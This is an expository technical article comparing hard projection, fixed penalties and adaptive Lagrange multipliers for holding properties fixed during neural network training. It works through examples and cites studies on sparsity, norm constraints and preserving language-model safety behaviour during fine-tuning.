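# Hard projection and soft penalties for enforcing invariants in neural network training

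## What it means to hold a property fixed during training

A neural network uses a large collection of numbers, its weights, to turn inputs into outputs. Training changes the weights in many small steps until the network does its task well. Sometimes a property of the network must stay fixed during training. For example, a set of weights may have to keep a certain size, or a chatbot may have to keep refusing dangerous requests while it learns to answer medical questions. Such a property is called an *invariant*. Researchers enforce invariants in two main ways. A *soft penalty* worsens the network's training score when it breaks the property, so training can still accept a small violation in exchange for better performance. *Hard projection* replaces any forbidden setting of the weights with the nearest permitted one. Other methods adjust the penalty during training or ensure that no step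 can break the property.

### A vector that must keep length one

Let the weights be $w = (0.6, 0.8)$. Drawn as an arrow, this vector has length $\sqrt{0.36 + 0.64} = 1$, and suppose the length has to stay there. (There are practical reasons to want this. Thinking Machines' *Modular Manifolds*, an essay from an AI company, points out that very large or very small numbers cause numerical trouble, and that the size of an update relative to the weights strongly affects how fast a network learns.) Training tries to lower a *loss*, $L(w)$, a number that measures how badly the network does on its training data. The gradient $\nabla L(w)$ records how fast the loss rises as each weight increases, and *gradient descent* takes a small step the other way:

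$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \, \nabla L(w)$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. With $\eta = 0.1$ and a gradient of $(-1, 0)$, the step leads to $(0.7, 0.8)$, whose length is about 1.063. The rule does not constrain the length, so the next step will probably change it again.

One could add to the loss a penalty that grows as the vector's length moves away from one. The penalty's gradient shrinks to zero as the length approaches one, so training usually settles slightly off the target, where this gradient and the task's gradient cancel. One could also adjust the weight on the violation during training, raising it for as long as the vector stays too long. This adjustable weight is called a *Lagrange multiplier*.

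Another option is to take the step and then rescale the vector. Dividing $(0.7, 0.8)$ by its length gives $(0.659, 0.753)$, the closest vector of length one. This projection works every time, but it changes how far the vector moves. Here the step was 0.1 long, but the vector ended up only about 0.075 from where it began. Thinking Machines prefer to move along the sphere, so that the learning rate matches the distance travelled.

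To move along the sphere, one removes from the gradient the part that points along $w$. In the example this leaves $(-0.64, 0.48)$, and the step ends at $(0.664, 0.752)$, with length 1.003. This is much closer to 1, but a straight step still leaves a curved surface, so these methods finish with a small correction called a *retraction*. Without it, each sideways step adds its own squared length to the squared length of $w$, by Pythagoras, so ten thousand steps of length 0.01 would take the vector from length 1 to about 1.41. *MuonGS* (2026), which presents a language-model optimizer that deliberately skips the rescaling, proves a matching general bound. With a constant learning rate and update directions of bounded size, the weights' norm grows at most in proportion to the square root of the number of steps.

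The last option, called *reparameterization*, is to write $w = u/\|u\|$ and train $u$ instead. The vector $u$ can take any nonzero value, and $w$ always has length one.

### Momentum and Adam

Practical training rarely uses the plain rule above. Computing the gradient over all the data at every step would be too slow, so *stochastic gradient descent* computes it on a small random batch, which makes it noisy. *Momentum* smooths the noise by stepping along a running average of recent gradients. Adam, which Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, introduced, keeps that average and adds a second one, of the squared gradient. Writing $\nabla L_t$ for the gradient at step $t$, the full update is

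$$m_t = \beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)\, \nabla L_t, \qquad v_t = \beta_2 v_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)\, (\nabla L_t)^2$$

$$\hat m_t = \frac{m_t}{1-\beta_1^t}, \qquad \hat v_t = \frac{v_t}{1-\beta_2^t}, \qquad w_t = w_{t-1} - \eta \, \frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t} + \epsilon}$$

Every operation acts on each weight separately. Both averages start at zero, which biases them towards zero early on, and the hats mark the averages corrected for this bias. Kingma and Ba suggest $\beta_1 = 0.9$, $\beta_2 = 0.999$, $\eta = 0.001$ and $\epsilon = 10^{-8}$, where $\epsilon$ only prevents division by zero. The two averages $m$ and $v$, which are kept from one step to the next, are Adam's *optimizer state*.

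Because Adam divides $\hat m$ by $\sqrt{\hat v}$, making every gradient a hundred times larger would scale both equally and leave the step unchanged. Each weight therefore moves by roughly $\eta$ at most, whatever the scale of the loss. But the division also changes the direction of the step. On the first step, Adam moves every weight with a nonzero gradient by almost exactly $\eta$. Given the gradient $(-0.64, 0.48)$, which is tangent to the sphere, it moves the two weights by equal amounts, so the step is no longer tangent. A constraint on the gradient therefore need not hold for the *applied update*, the change that reaches the weights, or vice versa.

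Many training runs also apply *weight decay*, which shrinks the weights a little at every step. The rule becomes $w_{t+1} = (1 - \eta\lambda)\, w_t - \eta u_t$, where $u_t$ is the optimizer's proposed direction and $\lambda$ is the strength of the decay. AdamW is Adam with this addition. Weight decay keeps the weights from growing without limit but does not hold the length of the weight vector at a particular value.

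### Constraints, feasible sets and singular values

A *constraint* is the invariant in mathematical form. An equality constraint has the form $c(w) = 0$, where $c(w) = \|w\|^2 - 1$ for the unit vector. An inequality constraint has the form $g(w) \le b$, which allows $g(w)$ to take any value up to $b$. Kim, Won and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization*, express the preservation of safety as an inequality constraint. After a language model has learned a new task, its loss on a set of safe refusals may exceed the original loss by no more than a small tolerance.

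The *feasible set* contains all weight settings that satisfy the constraint. If a vector of two weights must have length exactly one, the feasible set is a circle. If its length must be at most one, the set is the whole disc. Constrained training aims to find the feasible point with the lowest loss, a standard definition restated in *Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025). A point outside the set is inadmissible however low its loss, which makes the constraint a requirement rather than a preference.

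Most weights in a network sit in matrices, and a matrix's size can be measured in several ways. The *singular values* of a matrix $W$ measure how much it stretches inputs along a particular set of perpendicular directions. In symbols, $W = \sum_i \sigma_i u_i v_i^\top$, which means that for each $i$ the matrix takes the input's component along $v_i$, multiplies it by the singular value $\sigma_i$ and outputs the result along $u_i$. The largest singular value is the *spectral norm*, the most the matrix can stretch any input. The *Frobenius norm* is the square root of the sum of the squared singular values, which equals the ordinary length of the matrix's entries treated as one long vector. The choice of norm matters because matrices with the same Frobenius norm can act differently on inputs. For example, a matrix with singular values 1 and 1 has the same Frobenius norm as one with singular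 values 1.41 and 0, but the second maps every input along one direction to zero.

### Weights, updates, outputs and averages

Constraints on **weights** are the easiest to verify. Checking whether a vector has length one, or whether the columns of a matrix are perpendicular, requires computing only a few products, without any data.

The same goes for **updates**. Chavan, Sareen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Continual Learning*, let a language model learn a new task only through changes that avoid the directions with the largest singular values, on the theory that those directions carry what the model already knows. If $U_k$ and $V_k$ hold the top $k$ output and input directions, the method replaces each proposed change $\Delta W$ by

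$$(I - U_k U_k^\top)\, \Delta W \,(I - V_k V_k^\top)$$

and anyone can confirm that nothing remains along the protected directions by multiplying the result by $U_k^\top$ and $V_k$.

**Activations and outputs** depend on the input as well as the weights. Activations are the intermediate values inside the network, and normalization layers already control their size by rescaling them for every input. How hard it is to check a constraint on outputs depends on how many inputs the constraint covers. For one input, running the network is enough. For a whole region, such as every image within a tiny distance of a given photograph, checking requires proving a bound that covers infinitely many cases. An annual competition compares software that does this, but *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) still calls neural network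 verification an open problem. The largest network among its benchmarks has 138 million parameters. The two standalone vision transformers, which are related to today's language models, have fewer than 80,000 each, because the team that proposed them made them shallow and narrow to keep the problem tractable. A constraint covering all dangerous requests would be harder still to verify, because that set lacks the simple mathematical description that a region of images has.

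The last kind of property is **average behaviour over data**, such as how often a chatbot gives a harmful answer in ordinary use. Nobody has the full distribution of future conversations, so one can only estimate this rate from samples. During training, the samples are small batches. Ramirez and colleagues also note that a constraint that holds on the training data may fail on new data.

Even a very large sample can miss rare failures. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI replayed past ChatGPT conversations with a new model's answers to forecast how often it would misbehave after release, analysing about 1.3 million conversations in all. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a one in ten chance of appearing in a sample of one million, and a million conversations without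 a failure rule out, at 95% confidence, only rates above roughly three per million. Other sources of error mattered more than sample size. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 put one misbehaviour at 1.7 cases per 100,000 when the real figure was 35.2, a 21-fold error that seems to come mostly from differences between the simulated environment and the real one. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) extrapolates from the queries most likely to trigger a failure and reports forecasts that hold for up to a thousand times more queries than were tested, though such forecasts can still be wrong.

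Boero, Hounie and colleagues observe in *Everywhere Learning* (2026) that a limit on the mean does not limit how often single cases exceed it or by how much, and a model can meet the limit overall while systematically failing one group of users. They propose constraints that apply to every data point instead. Because training still uses only finitely many points, the most one can hope for is a guarantee that, with high probability over the draw of the training sample, the result approximately satisfies the constraints. Chamon and Ribeiro set out this kind of guarantee for average constraints in *Probably Approximately Correct Constrained Learning* (2020). In the version that Boero and colleagues use, "approximately" means that the constraint may fail on a small fraction of the data.

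### Three questions for any method

Does the property hold exactly? How much does enforcing it reduce task performance and increase computation? Does the enforced property imply the intended one?

Computers round, so a property held "exactly" is held only to within rounding error. After rescaling, a vector has length one up to the last few digits, which is harmless for most purposes. Rounding matters more for proofs near a boundary. Ladner and colleagues had to fix the software version and hardware on which they checked counterexamples, since the same network can give slightly different outputs on different systems. Rescaling restores the property after every step, whereas a multiplier may take much of the run to reduce the violation. For a limit on average behaviour, any method can give only a good estimate at best.

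*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (Wen, Dang and colleagues, 2026) applies the rescaling idea to whole matrices in language-model training. Its method, Hyperball, scales each update to a set size, applies it, then restores the matrix to its initial Frobenius norm. For an $N \times N$ matrix, this takes on the order of $N^2$ operations. Fixing the spectral norm exactly would generally take on the order of $N^3$, or about four thousand times as many for $N = 4{,}096$. A constraint can hurt performance on the task by excluding good solutions, but this one probably excludes very little, since normalization layers make the overall scale of many matrices nearly irrelevant to the loss.

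Muon, an optimizer that evens out the singular values of each update, did better with Hyperball than with weight decay. At 1.2 billion parameters, AdamW would have needed 20–30% more training text to match Muon with Hyperball, and about 10% more to match Muon with weight decay. Hyperball fixes the size of both the weights and the updates, so the comparison does not show how much either contributes. *MuonGS*, which lets the weight norm drift upwards, reached lower prediction error than Muon with Hyperball in long runs on models of up to one billion parameters. Controlling the norm seems to matter, but it may not have to stay exactly constant.

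The third question bears most on safety, and a method can pass the other two but fail this one. In a small test on a toy task, Chavan and colleagues compared two ways of combining their projection with Adam. Both left the protected directions exactly unchanged, but those directions evidently did not cover everything the model had learned, because its prediction error on unrelated sentences rose by 0.13 with one combination and by 3.28 with the other. With no constraint, it rose by 13.0.

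Kim and colleagues found something similar for refusals. They identified the weights that mattered most for safety in a safety-tuned Llama-2-7B model, froze them and fine-tuned the rest. They measured harm with a score averaged over direct harmful requests and three jailbreak methods. The score was 53.84 with nothing frozen. Although freezing satisfies the constraint on the weights exactly, the score was still 33.95, 21.44 and 18.43 with 10%, 30% and 50% frozen. Freezing just 10% in a different coordinate system, built from the model's activations on harmful prompts paired with refusals, lowered it to 14.67, so what they froze mattered more than how much.

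It is unclear whether any choice would be good enough. In *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) found that, in five open models, the weight directions most associated with safety training also carried general learning, and that constraining them "regulates the magnitude of behavioral change, but not its ethical nature." They derived their directions from differences between models' weights rather than from activations on safety examples, so their result does not directly contradict the improvement Kim and colleagues report. But it makes it less likely that the weights contain a separate "safety part" that could be frozen.

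## Fixed penalties in the loss

The simplest way to enforce an invariant is to add a penalty term to the loss and keep its weight fixed for the whole run. According to *Neural Slack Variables for Shape Constraints* (2026), this is the default in deep learning. It works with the existing optimizer and training code.

"Penalty" can refer to two kinds of term added to the loss. One measures the violation, so it is zero whenever the constraint holds. The other is a fixed multiple of the constrained quantity itself, such as the number of nonzero weights, so it keeps pushing that quantity down even after the limit is met.

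### How much violation a quadratic penalty leaves

Suppose training should minimize $f(w)$ subject to $c(w) = 0$. The quadratic penalty method minimizes

$$Q(w) = f(w) + \frac{\rho}{2}\, c(w)^2$$

instead, where $\rho > 0$ sets the strength. (Under plain gradient descent, weight decay is a penalty of this kind on the length of the weight vector, with a target of zero. Soft orthogonality penalties do the same for the distance between $W^\top W$ and the identity matrix.) At a minimum of $Q$ the gradient is zero:

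$$\nabla f(w) + \rho\, c(w)\, \nabla c(w) = 0$$

The solution $w^*$ of the constrained problem satisfies a similar equation. The loss may still have a slope there, but only in the direction that would break the constraint, so $\nabla f(w^*) + \lambda^* \nabla c(w^*) = 0$ for some number $\lambda^*$. This is the true Lagrange multiplier, and it gives the rate at which the loss would fall if one relaxed the constraint slightly. In the first equation $\rho\, c(w)$ stands where $\lambda^*$ stands in the second, so

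$$c(w) \approx \frac{\lambda^*}{\rho}$$

Unless the multiplier is zero, the violation vanishes only as $\rho$ goes to infinity. Nocedal and Wright (2006) prove this limit under standard conditions in the textbook chapter *Penalty and Augmented Lagrangian Methods*.

For a concrete case, take $f(x) = (x-2)^2$ with the constraint $x = 1$, and add the penalty $\rho(x-1)^2$. (Without the factor of one half, this is twice as strong as in the general formula.) Setting the derivative to zero gives

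$$2(x-2) + 2\rho(x-1) = 0, \qquad x = \frac{2+\rho}{1+\rho} = 1 + \frac{1}{1+\rho}$$

The solution is 1.1 at $\rho = 9$ and 1.01 at $\rho = 99$, so it violates the constraint by 0.1 and 0.01. The true multiplier is 2, so the approximation predicts violations of $1/\rho$, or 0.111 and 0.0101, which are close to the actual values. Each further decimal place of accuracy requires a penalty about ten times as strong.

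A very large $\rho$ makes the loss steeply curved, which forces a small learning rate. Gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ multiplies the distance to the minimum by $1 - 2\eta(1+\rho)$ at every step, and it diverges unless $\eta$ is below $1/(1+\rho)$. That limit is 0.1 for $\rho = 9$ and 0.01 for $\rho = 99$. With only one variable, the smaller learning rate does little harm because the gradient has grown by the same factor. But a network has many directions in which the penalty adds no curvature, and the smaller learning rate slows progress along them. Suppose the loss also contains $(y-3)^2$, where $y$ is unconstrained. At the largest stable learning rate, cutting the error in $y$ tenfold takes about 10 steps when $\rho = 9$ and about 114 when $\rho = 99$. Nocedal and Wright show that, in general, curvature across the constraint grows in proportion to $\rho$, while curvature along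 it stays roughly constant.

The classical remedy is to start with a small $\rho$, minimize, raise $\rho$, and continue from the point just found. Nocedal and Wright suggest multiplying $\rho$ by about 1.5 when the last round took a lot of computation and by 10 when it took little. If every round finds the global minimum, the limit solves the constrained problem. Neural network training can't guarantee global minima, and if each round finds only a point where the gradient is close to zero, the guarantee is much weaker. The sequence can then converge to a point that violates the constraint but where no small change reduces the violation to first order. If the initial $\rho$ is too small, the penalized loss may also have no minimum, as happens for $-5x^2 + y^2$ with the constraint $x = 1$ when $\rho$ is below 10. *Neural Slack Variables for Shape Constraints* points out that deep learning practitioners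 mostly set these considerations aside.

The same paper describes another failure that no value of $\rho$ can fix. Some constraints apply over a whole range of inputs, such as the requirement that a network's output never fall as its input rises. In practice, the penalty is computed only on a finite grid of inputs, so the network can violate the constraint between grid points even when the penalty is zero.

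### Exact penalties and their kink

Replacing the square with an absolute value removes the leftover violation if $\rho$ is large enough. In the example, the loss becomes $(x-2)^2 + \rho|x-1|$. With $\rho = 1$ the minimum is at 1.5, a worse violation than before. But once $\rho$ exceeds 2, the true multiplier, the loss rises on both sides of $x = 1$, so the minimum stays at exactly 1 however large $\rho$ becomes. Nocedal and Wright give the general theorem that, under standard conditions, the constrained solution is a local minimum of the penalized loss whenever $\rho$ exceeds the largest multiplier in absolute value.

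The absolute value has a kink at zero, and every exact penalty of this type needs one. A smooth penalty that is smallest at zero violation has zero slope there, so it adds nothing to the gradient at the constrained solution. That solution could then minimize the total loss only if the gradient of the task loss were also zero there. It usually isn't, because otherwise the constraint would hardly matter.

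Gradient descent with a fixed learning rate has trouble settling at a kink. With $\rho = 3$ and $\eta = 0.01$, the slope is about $-5$ just below $x = 1$ and about 1 just above it, so the iterate repeatedly jumps up by about 0.05 and moves back down in steps of about 0.01. The minimum satisfies the constraint exactly, but the weights at any given step probably don't, unless the learning rate shrinks towards zero.

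The other difficulty is choosing $\rho$, because the multiplier is not known in advance. If $\rho$ is too small, the solution violates the constraint, and if it is far too large, the loss becomes hard to minimize. Nocedal and Wright report that such penalties fell out of favour in the 1990s because of this difficulty, before better rules for updating $\rho$ revived interest in them.

An inequality $g(w) \le b$ works the same way, with the penalty $\rho \max(0,\, g(w) - b)$. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) uses a fixed penalty of this form to train a language model on separate helpfulness and harm scores. With a weight of 30, every test response stayed within the harm limit, including responses to jailbreak prompts. With a weight that varied between 3 and 10 during training, many jailbreak responses still exceeded the limit. The stronger penalty also lowered helpfulness substantially, partly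 because it discouraged answers that were safe but close to the limit. This is evidence that a strong enough fixed penalty can enforce a limit, but weaker evidence that fixed weights work better than varying ones, since the fixed weight was at least three times as large.

### Weighted sums and the answers they cannot reach

The other kind of penalty adds the constrained quantity itself, giving $f(w) + c\,g(w)$, where $c$ is now a fixed coefficient. The limit $b$ does not appear in this formula, and subtracting it from $g(w)$ would not change the gradient. Ramirez and colleagues criticize this weighted sum but exempt classical penalties on the violation. They originally titled their paper *Adopt Constraints Over Penalties in Deep Learning*, and later narrowed "Penalties" to "Fixed Penalties".

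Weighted sums are common. *You Only Train Once* (2025) found that 10 of the first 20 papers listed for CVPR 2024, a large computer vision conference, optimized one. Many of those sums probably balance several goals without enforcing any requirement, so the count doesn't show how often people misuse the technique.

In simple problems, a weighted sum can find the constrained answer. For $(x-2)^2$ with the constraint $x \le 1$, the sum $(x-2)^2 + cx$ has its minimum at $2 - c/2$, which equals the correct answer, 1, when $c = 2$. A coefficient of 1.8 gives 1.1 and 2.2 gives 0.9, whereas the absolute-value penalty gave the correct answer for every coefficient above 2. Ramirez and colleagues prove that a suitable coefficient, equal to the true multiplier, exists whenever the objective and the inequality constraints are convex (bowl-shaped), any equality constraints are linear, and the usual multiplier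 conditions hold.

*What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) proves a similar result for a language model's distribution of answers, under a limit on how far their mix of perspectives may diverge from a reference mix. If the limit is above zero and restricts the model, some finite penalty gives the constrained optimum. An exact match generally requires an infinite penalty, because the divergence measure is smooth and flat at zero. The proof treats the answer probabilities as free variables, and the problem is generally no longer convex once a network's weights determine them.

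Without convexity, there may be no suitable coefficient. Ramirez and colleagues show this with one variable:

$$\min_{x \in [0,\, \pi/2]} \cos x \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sin x \le \epsilon, \qquad 0 < \epsilon < 1$$

The cosine falls as $x$ grows, so the best permitted point is the largest one, $x^* = \arcsin \epsilon$. For $\epsilon = 0.6$ this is about 0.644, where the objective is 0.8. The weighted sum is $\cos x + c \sin x$. Its second derivative, $-\cos x - c \sin x$, is negative throughout the interior, so its minimum is at one of the ends. The sum equals 1 at $x = 0$ and $c$ at $x = \pi/2$. If $c$ is below 1, the minimum is at $\pi/2$, which violates the constraint. If $c$ is above 1, the minimum is at 0, which satisfies the constraint but gives the worst possible objective. If $c$ equals 1, both ends are minima.

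Knowing the true multiplier doesn't help. For $\epsilon = 0.6$ the multiplier is 0.75, and with that coefficient the weighted sum has zero slope at $x^*$. But $x^*$ is a local maximum of the sum, so gradient descent started nearby moves away from the correct answer.

Plotting the objective against the constrained quantity shows the reason. As $x$ varies, the pair $(\cos x, \sin x)$ traces a quarter circle from $(1, 0)$ to $(0, 1)$. All pairs with the same weighted sum lie on a straight line, and the coefficient sets the line's slope. Minimizing the sum means sliding the line as far towards the origin as it can go while still touching the curve. Because the quarter circle bulges away from the origin, the last point of contact is always an endpoint. If the curve bulged towards the origin instead, changing the slope would move the point of contact along the curve, and each compromise could be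 reached with some coefficient.

Degrave and Korshunova (2021) explained the problem earlier in *Why are machine learning algorithms hard to tune?*, using the analogy of a pebble rolling down a tilted plane. They point out that when the trade-off curve is concave, changing the coefficient only changes which starting points lead to which end of the curve. Most real trade-off curves have both convex and concave parts, so a slight change in the coefficient can make the result jump. People usually plot only the total loss, which looks normal, and conclude that the coefficient needs more tuning.

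On the same problem, a penalty on the violation gives the loss $\cos x + \rho \max(0,\, \sin x - 0.6)$, whose global minimum is exactly $x^*$ for any $\rho$ above 2. Gradient descent can still miss this minimum. With $\rho = 3$, a run that starts above about 1.25 ends at $\pi/2$, which violates the constraint. Reaching $x^*$ therefore depends on the starting point, whereas the weighted sum has no minimum at $x^*$ to reach from any starting point.

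*Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* (2023) proves that weighted sums cannot in general reach every best trade-off between tasks, even for two-layer networks without nonlinearities. According to the paper, weighted sums still work well in practice, for reasons its theory does not explain. *Metanetworks as Regulatory Operators* (2025) compared a weighted sum with a method that does not assume convexity, in a test on reducing bias in predictions from the Adult dataset, a standard benchmark of census records. The two produced similar trade-off curves, but the weighted sum had to try more settings to cover its curve. The cosine example shows that a weighted sum can fail completely, but the evidence from trained networks suggests that the more likely problem is having to try more settings.

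### What it costs to find the coefficient

A penalty coefficient sets how heavily the constrained quantity counts relative to the task loss. It doesn't specify what level that quantity will reach, so the usual procedure is to train a model, measure the level, and retrain with a different coefficient if needed.

Gallego-Posada, Ramirez and colleagues (2022), in *Controlled Sparsity via Constrained Optimization*, studied fixed penalties for sparsity, where the aim is to switch off part of a network so that it takes less compute to run. Each unit gets a gate that can close, and the penalty is proportional to the expected share of gates that stay open, the *density*. On ResNet18, an image classifier, density stayed above 80% while the penalty coefficient rose by several orders of magnitude, then fell suddenly below 40%. Reaching 60% would have meant finding the narrow band of coefficients where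 density dropped.

Ramirez and colleagues repeated one of these experiments on a small network that classifies handwritten digits. They wanted a density of at most 50%, to within one percentage point, and searched by repeatedly halving the interval on a logarithmic scale. It took seven complete training runs:

| Run | Coefficient | Density | Training accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 84.5% | 99.97% |
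| 2 | 1 | 25.3% | 99.97% |
| 3 | 0.0316 | 68.1% | 99.96% |
| 4 | 0.178 | 54.2% | 100.00% |
| 5 | 0.422 | 39.0% | 100.00% |
| 6 | 0.274 | 46.9% | 99.99% |
| 7 | 0.221 | 50.5% | 99.99% |

The example is somewhat weaker evidence against fixed penalties than it looks. The second run already met the limit of 50%, and its training accuracy was within 0.03 percentage points of the best. The other five runs were used to get near the limit rather than below it. Ramirez and colleagues argue that overshooting wastes capacity and hurts performance, which is plausible for harder tasks, but these accuracies don't show it. The accepted model is also slightly over the stated limit, while the model from the sixth run was under it.

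Seven training runs take under an hour of computing for a small digit classifier, but even a second run may be infeasible for a large language model. The search also grows quickly with the number of constraints, since each coefficient affects the others' results. Gallego-Posada and colleagues set a separate density limit for each of 48 layers in a larger image classifier and consider it intractable to tune 48 coefficients by hand.

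A penalty weight that works in one setting may not work in another. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested fixed safety weights from 0.3 to 1000 in five simulated environments to find the largest that let an agent keep more than 75% of the reward it earned without any penalty. That weight was 1 in one environment, 10 in two and 30 in the other two. In the first environment, a weight of 3 reduced the reward by at least a quarter.

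### When a penalty is the right choice

Ramirez and colleagues have a further objection, which would apply even if finding the right coefficient took no effort. A fixed weighted sum allows a requirement to be traded away during training, and it gives no stated level to check the result against. Developers can then quietly relax the requirement by accepting whatever compromise the chosen coefficient produces. Someone who reads "coefficient 0.221" in a training script cannot tell that the limit was supposed to be 50%. Gallego-Posada and colleagues had earlier argued that the aim is to satisfy a constraint, not to optimize it. If two models both meet the limit, only task performance should decide between them, but a weighted sum keeps rewarding further reductions in the constrained quantity.

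This argument is strongest where nobody checks the finished model. But a developer can train with a penalty, publish a limit, and reject any model that exceeds it. The sparsity search worked roughly like that, with a target and a tolerance fixed beforehand. The developer mainly loses efficiency, because the limit plays no part in training and each rejected model wastes a full run. Those wasted runs could become a reason to relax the limit, so some concern about accountability remains.

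Ramirez and colleagues grant that penalties suit quantities that should be discouraged rather than capped, where the problem itself sets no sharp limit. They also grant that penalties let a team keep its existing loss, optimizer and schedule, and that moderate tuning often gives an acceptable result. But they hold that an acceptable compromise is different from meeting a requirement. They also address the objections that constrained training can oscillate or diverge and may not carry over to new data, replying that a penalized version is just as noisy and non-convex and need not generalize any better. That seems right, but it is a reason to doubt both methods rather than to prefer constraints.

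Ramirez and colleagues recommend penalties for soft preferences and constraints for non-negotiable requirements. A quantity calls for a constraint if it has to stay above, below or within some meaningful threshold. Keeping weights fairly small to reduce overfitting is a preference, since no particular size is forbidden. A cap on how often a chatbot may give dangerous instructions is a requirement. Many cases relevant to safety are harder to sort because people care about a requirement but can only measure a proxy with no obvious threshold. Ramirez and colleagues list such proxies among the cases where a penalty may fit better.

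The rule concerns how to state the problem and leaves the choice of algorithm open. One can state a constraint and still enforce it with an exact penalty, if $\rho$ is large enough and someone checks the result. For requirements with a convenient structure, such as keeping a vector at length one, Ramirez and colleagues recommend methods that satisfy the constraint at every step. For large networks without such structure, they would start with an adjustable Lagrange multiplier.

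## Lagrange multipliers that adjust the penalty during training

The Lagrangian method starts from a guess at the right penalty coefficient, usually zero, and corrects it at every step according to the measured violation. To minimize $f(w)$ subject to $g(w) \le b$, it uses the *Lagrangian*

$$\mathcal{L}(w, \lambda) = f(w) + \lambda\,\big(g(w) - b\big), \qquad \lambda \ge 0$$

and looks for weights that make this small and a multiplier $\lambda$ that makes it large. If $w$ breaks the limit, raising $\lambda$ makes the Lagrangian as large as one likes. If $w$ respects the limit, the best the multiplier can do is bring the second term to zero. Minimizing against a multiplier that always responds this way is the same as solving the constrained problem. In practice the two take turns:

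$$\lambda_{t+1} = \max\big(0,\; \lambda_t + \alpha\,(g(w_t) - b)\big)$$

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\,\big(\nabla f(w_t) + \lambda_{t+1} \nabla g(w_t)\big)$$

The multiplier rises while $g(w)$ is above the limit and falls while it is below, at a speed set by the step size $\alpha$. It is kept at or above zero because a negative multiplier would reward violations. For an equality constraint $c(w) = 0$, the multiplier can be negative because the violation can have either sign. If $\alpha = 0$, the multiplier stays constant and the method reduces to a fixed weighted sum of the loss and the penalty.

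Once the multiplier stops changing, either $g(w) = b$ or the multiplier is zero and $g(w)$ is within the limit. The constraint therefore holds for any positive step size $\alpha$, without the leftover violation of a quadratic penalty. Ramirez and colleagues stress that training with a bad penalty coefficient solves the wrong problem, whereas a bad step size only affects how well training solves the right one.

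### A few steps by hand

Take $(x-2)^2$ with the constraint $x \le 1$ again, where the true multiplier is 2. Start at $x = 2$ and $\lambda = 0$, with $\eta = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 1$. The violation is 1, so $\lambda$ becomes 1. The slope of the Lagrangian, $2(x-2) + \lambda$, is then 1, and $x$ moves to 1.9. Continuing in the same way gives:

| Step | $\lambda$ | $x$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.90 |
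| 2 | 1.90 | 1.73 |
| 3 | 2.63 | 1.52 |
| 4 | 3.15 | 1.30 |
| 5 | 3.45 | 1.10 |
| 6 | 3.55 | 0.92 |
| 9 | 2.97 | 0.67 |
| 16 | 1.49 | 1.03 |
| 19 | 1.69 | 1.11 |

By the third step the multiplier is already higher than it needs to be, but it keeps growing because $x$ is still above 1. The multiplier is the sum of all past violations (times $\alpha$), and by step 6 it has reached 3.55. It can fall back to 2 only if $x$ spends some time below 1, where the violations are negative. The multiplier then falls too far and the cycle repeats, though each swing here is about a third the size of the one before.

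A smaller $\alpha$ avoids the overshoot. In this example the oscillation disappears once $\alpha$ is below about 0.11. But at $\alpha = 0.01$ it takes about 450 steps to cut the remaining error tenfold, compared with about 20 at $\alpha = 1$.

### Friction, and what happens without it

Platt and Barr (1987), in *Constrained Differential Optimization*, explained these oscillations with an analogy from mechanics. They let the steps become infinitely small, so that $\dot w = -\nabla f - \lambda \nabla c$ and $\dot\lambda = c(w)$, where the dots mean rates of change. Differentiating the first equation and substituting the second gives

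$$\ddot w + A\,\dot w + c(w)\,\nabla c(w) = 0, \qquad A = \nabla^2 f + \lambda \nabla^2 c$$

This equation describes a mass on a spring. The last term pulls the weights towards the constraint, and $A$ acts as friction. If $A$ is positive definite, meaning the Lagrangian curves upwards in every direction, the motion loses energy and settles on the constraint.

But $A$ is the curvature of the Lagrangian with respect to the weights, and in a non-convex problem it can be negative. The friction then adds energy instead of removing it. In the cosine problem from the previous section, the curvature is negative for every value of the multiplier. When Ramirez and colleagues ran plain descent-ascent on that problem, the iterates either circled the solution or got stuck at an end of the interval.

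To fix this, Platt and Barr added the quadratic penalty $\frac{\rho}{2} c(w)^2$ while keeping the multiplier. This combination, the *augmented Lagrangian*, dates from 1969. At the solution, the penalty adds $\rho\, \nabla c\, \nabla c^\top$ to $A$, which damps movement across the constraint. Under standard conditions, the curvature along the constraint is already positive there, so some finite $\rho$ makes $A$ positive definite. The penalty vanishes where the constraint holds, so it does not shift the solution, and $\rho$ can usually be much smaller than with a penalty alone. In one of their tests, which matched a noisy signal to the nearest permutation matrix, the method without the penalty oscillated and never settled, and any $\rho$ from 0.02 to 2 stopped the oscillation.

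### PI control

Another way to add damping is to change how the multiplier moves. A *proportional-integral (PI) controller*, a standard device in engineering, responds to the current error as well as to the accumulated error. Applied to a multiplier, it gives

$$\lambda_{t+1} = \max\big(0,\; \lambda_t + \alpha\,(g(w_t) - b) + \kappa\,(g(w_t) - g(w_{t-1}))\big)$$

When the violation is shrinking, the new term is negative and slows the multiplier before it overshoots. On the toy problem with $\kappa = 4$, the multiplier goes 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875, halving its distance to 2 at each step. After 20 steps $x$ is 1.015, compared with 1.108 for the plain method. However, $x$ now violates the constraint slightly at every step of this run as it approaches the limit.

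Researchers first used such controllers on multipliers in reinforcement learning with safety limits. *On PI Controllers for Updating Lagrange Multipliers in Constrained Optimization* (Sohrabi, Ramirez and colleagues, 2024) tested a version on a ResNet18 image classifier whose constrained layers could each keep at most 30% of their connections. With plain ascent, the layers ended between 5 and 28 percentage points below the limit, so some lost nearly all their connections. With PI control, every layer ended between 1.7 points below the limit and 0.1 above it, and test accuracy rose from 84.1% to 86.2%. One value of $\kappa$ worked for all the layers. Raising $\kappa$ further eventually left the network above its limit, much as in the toy run.

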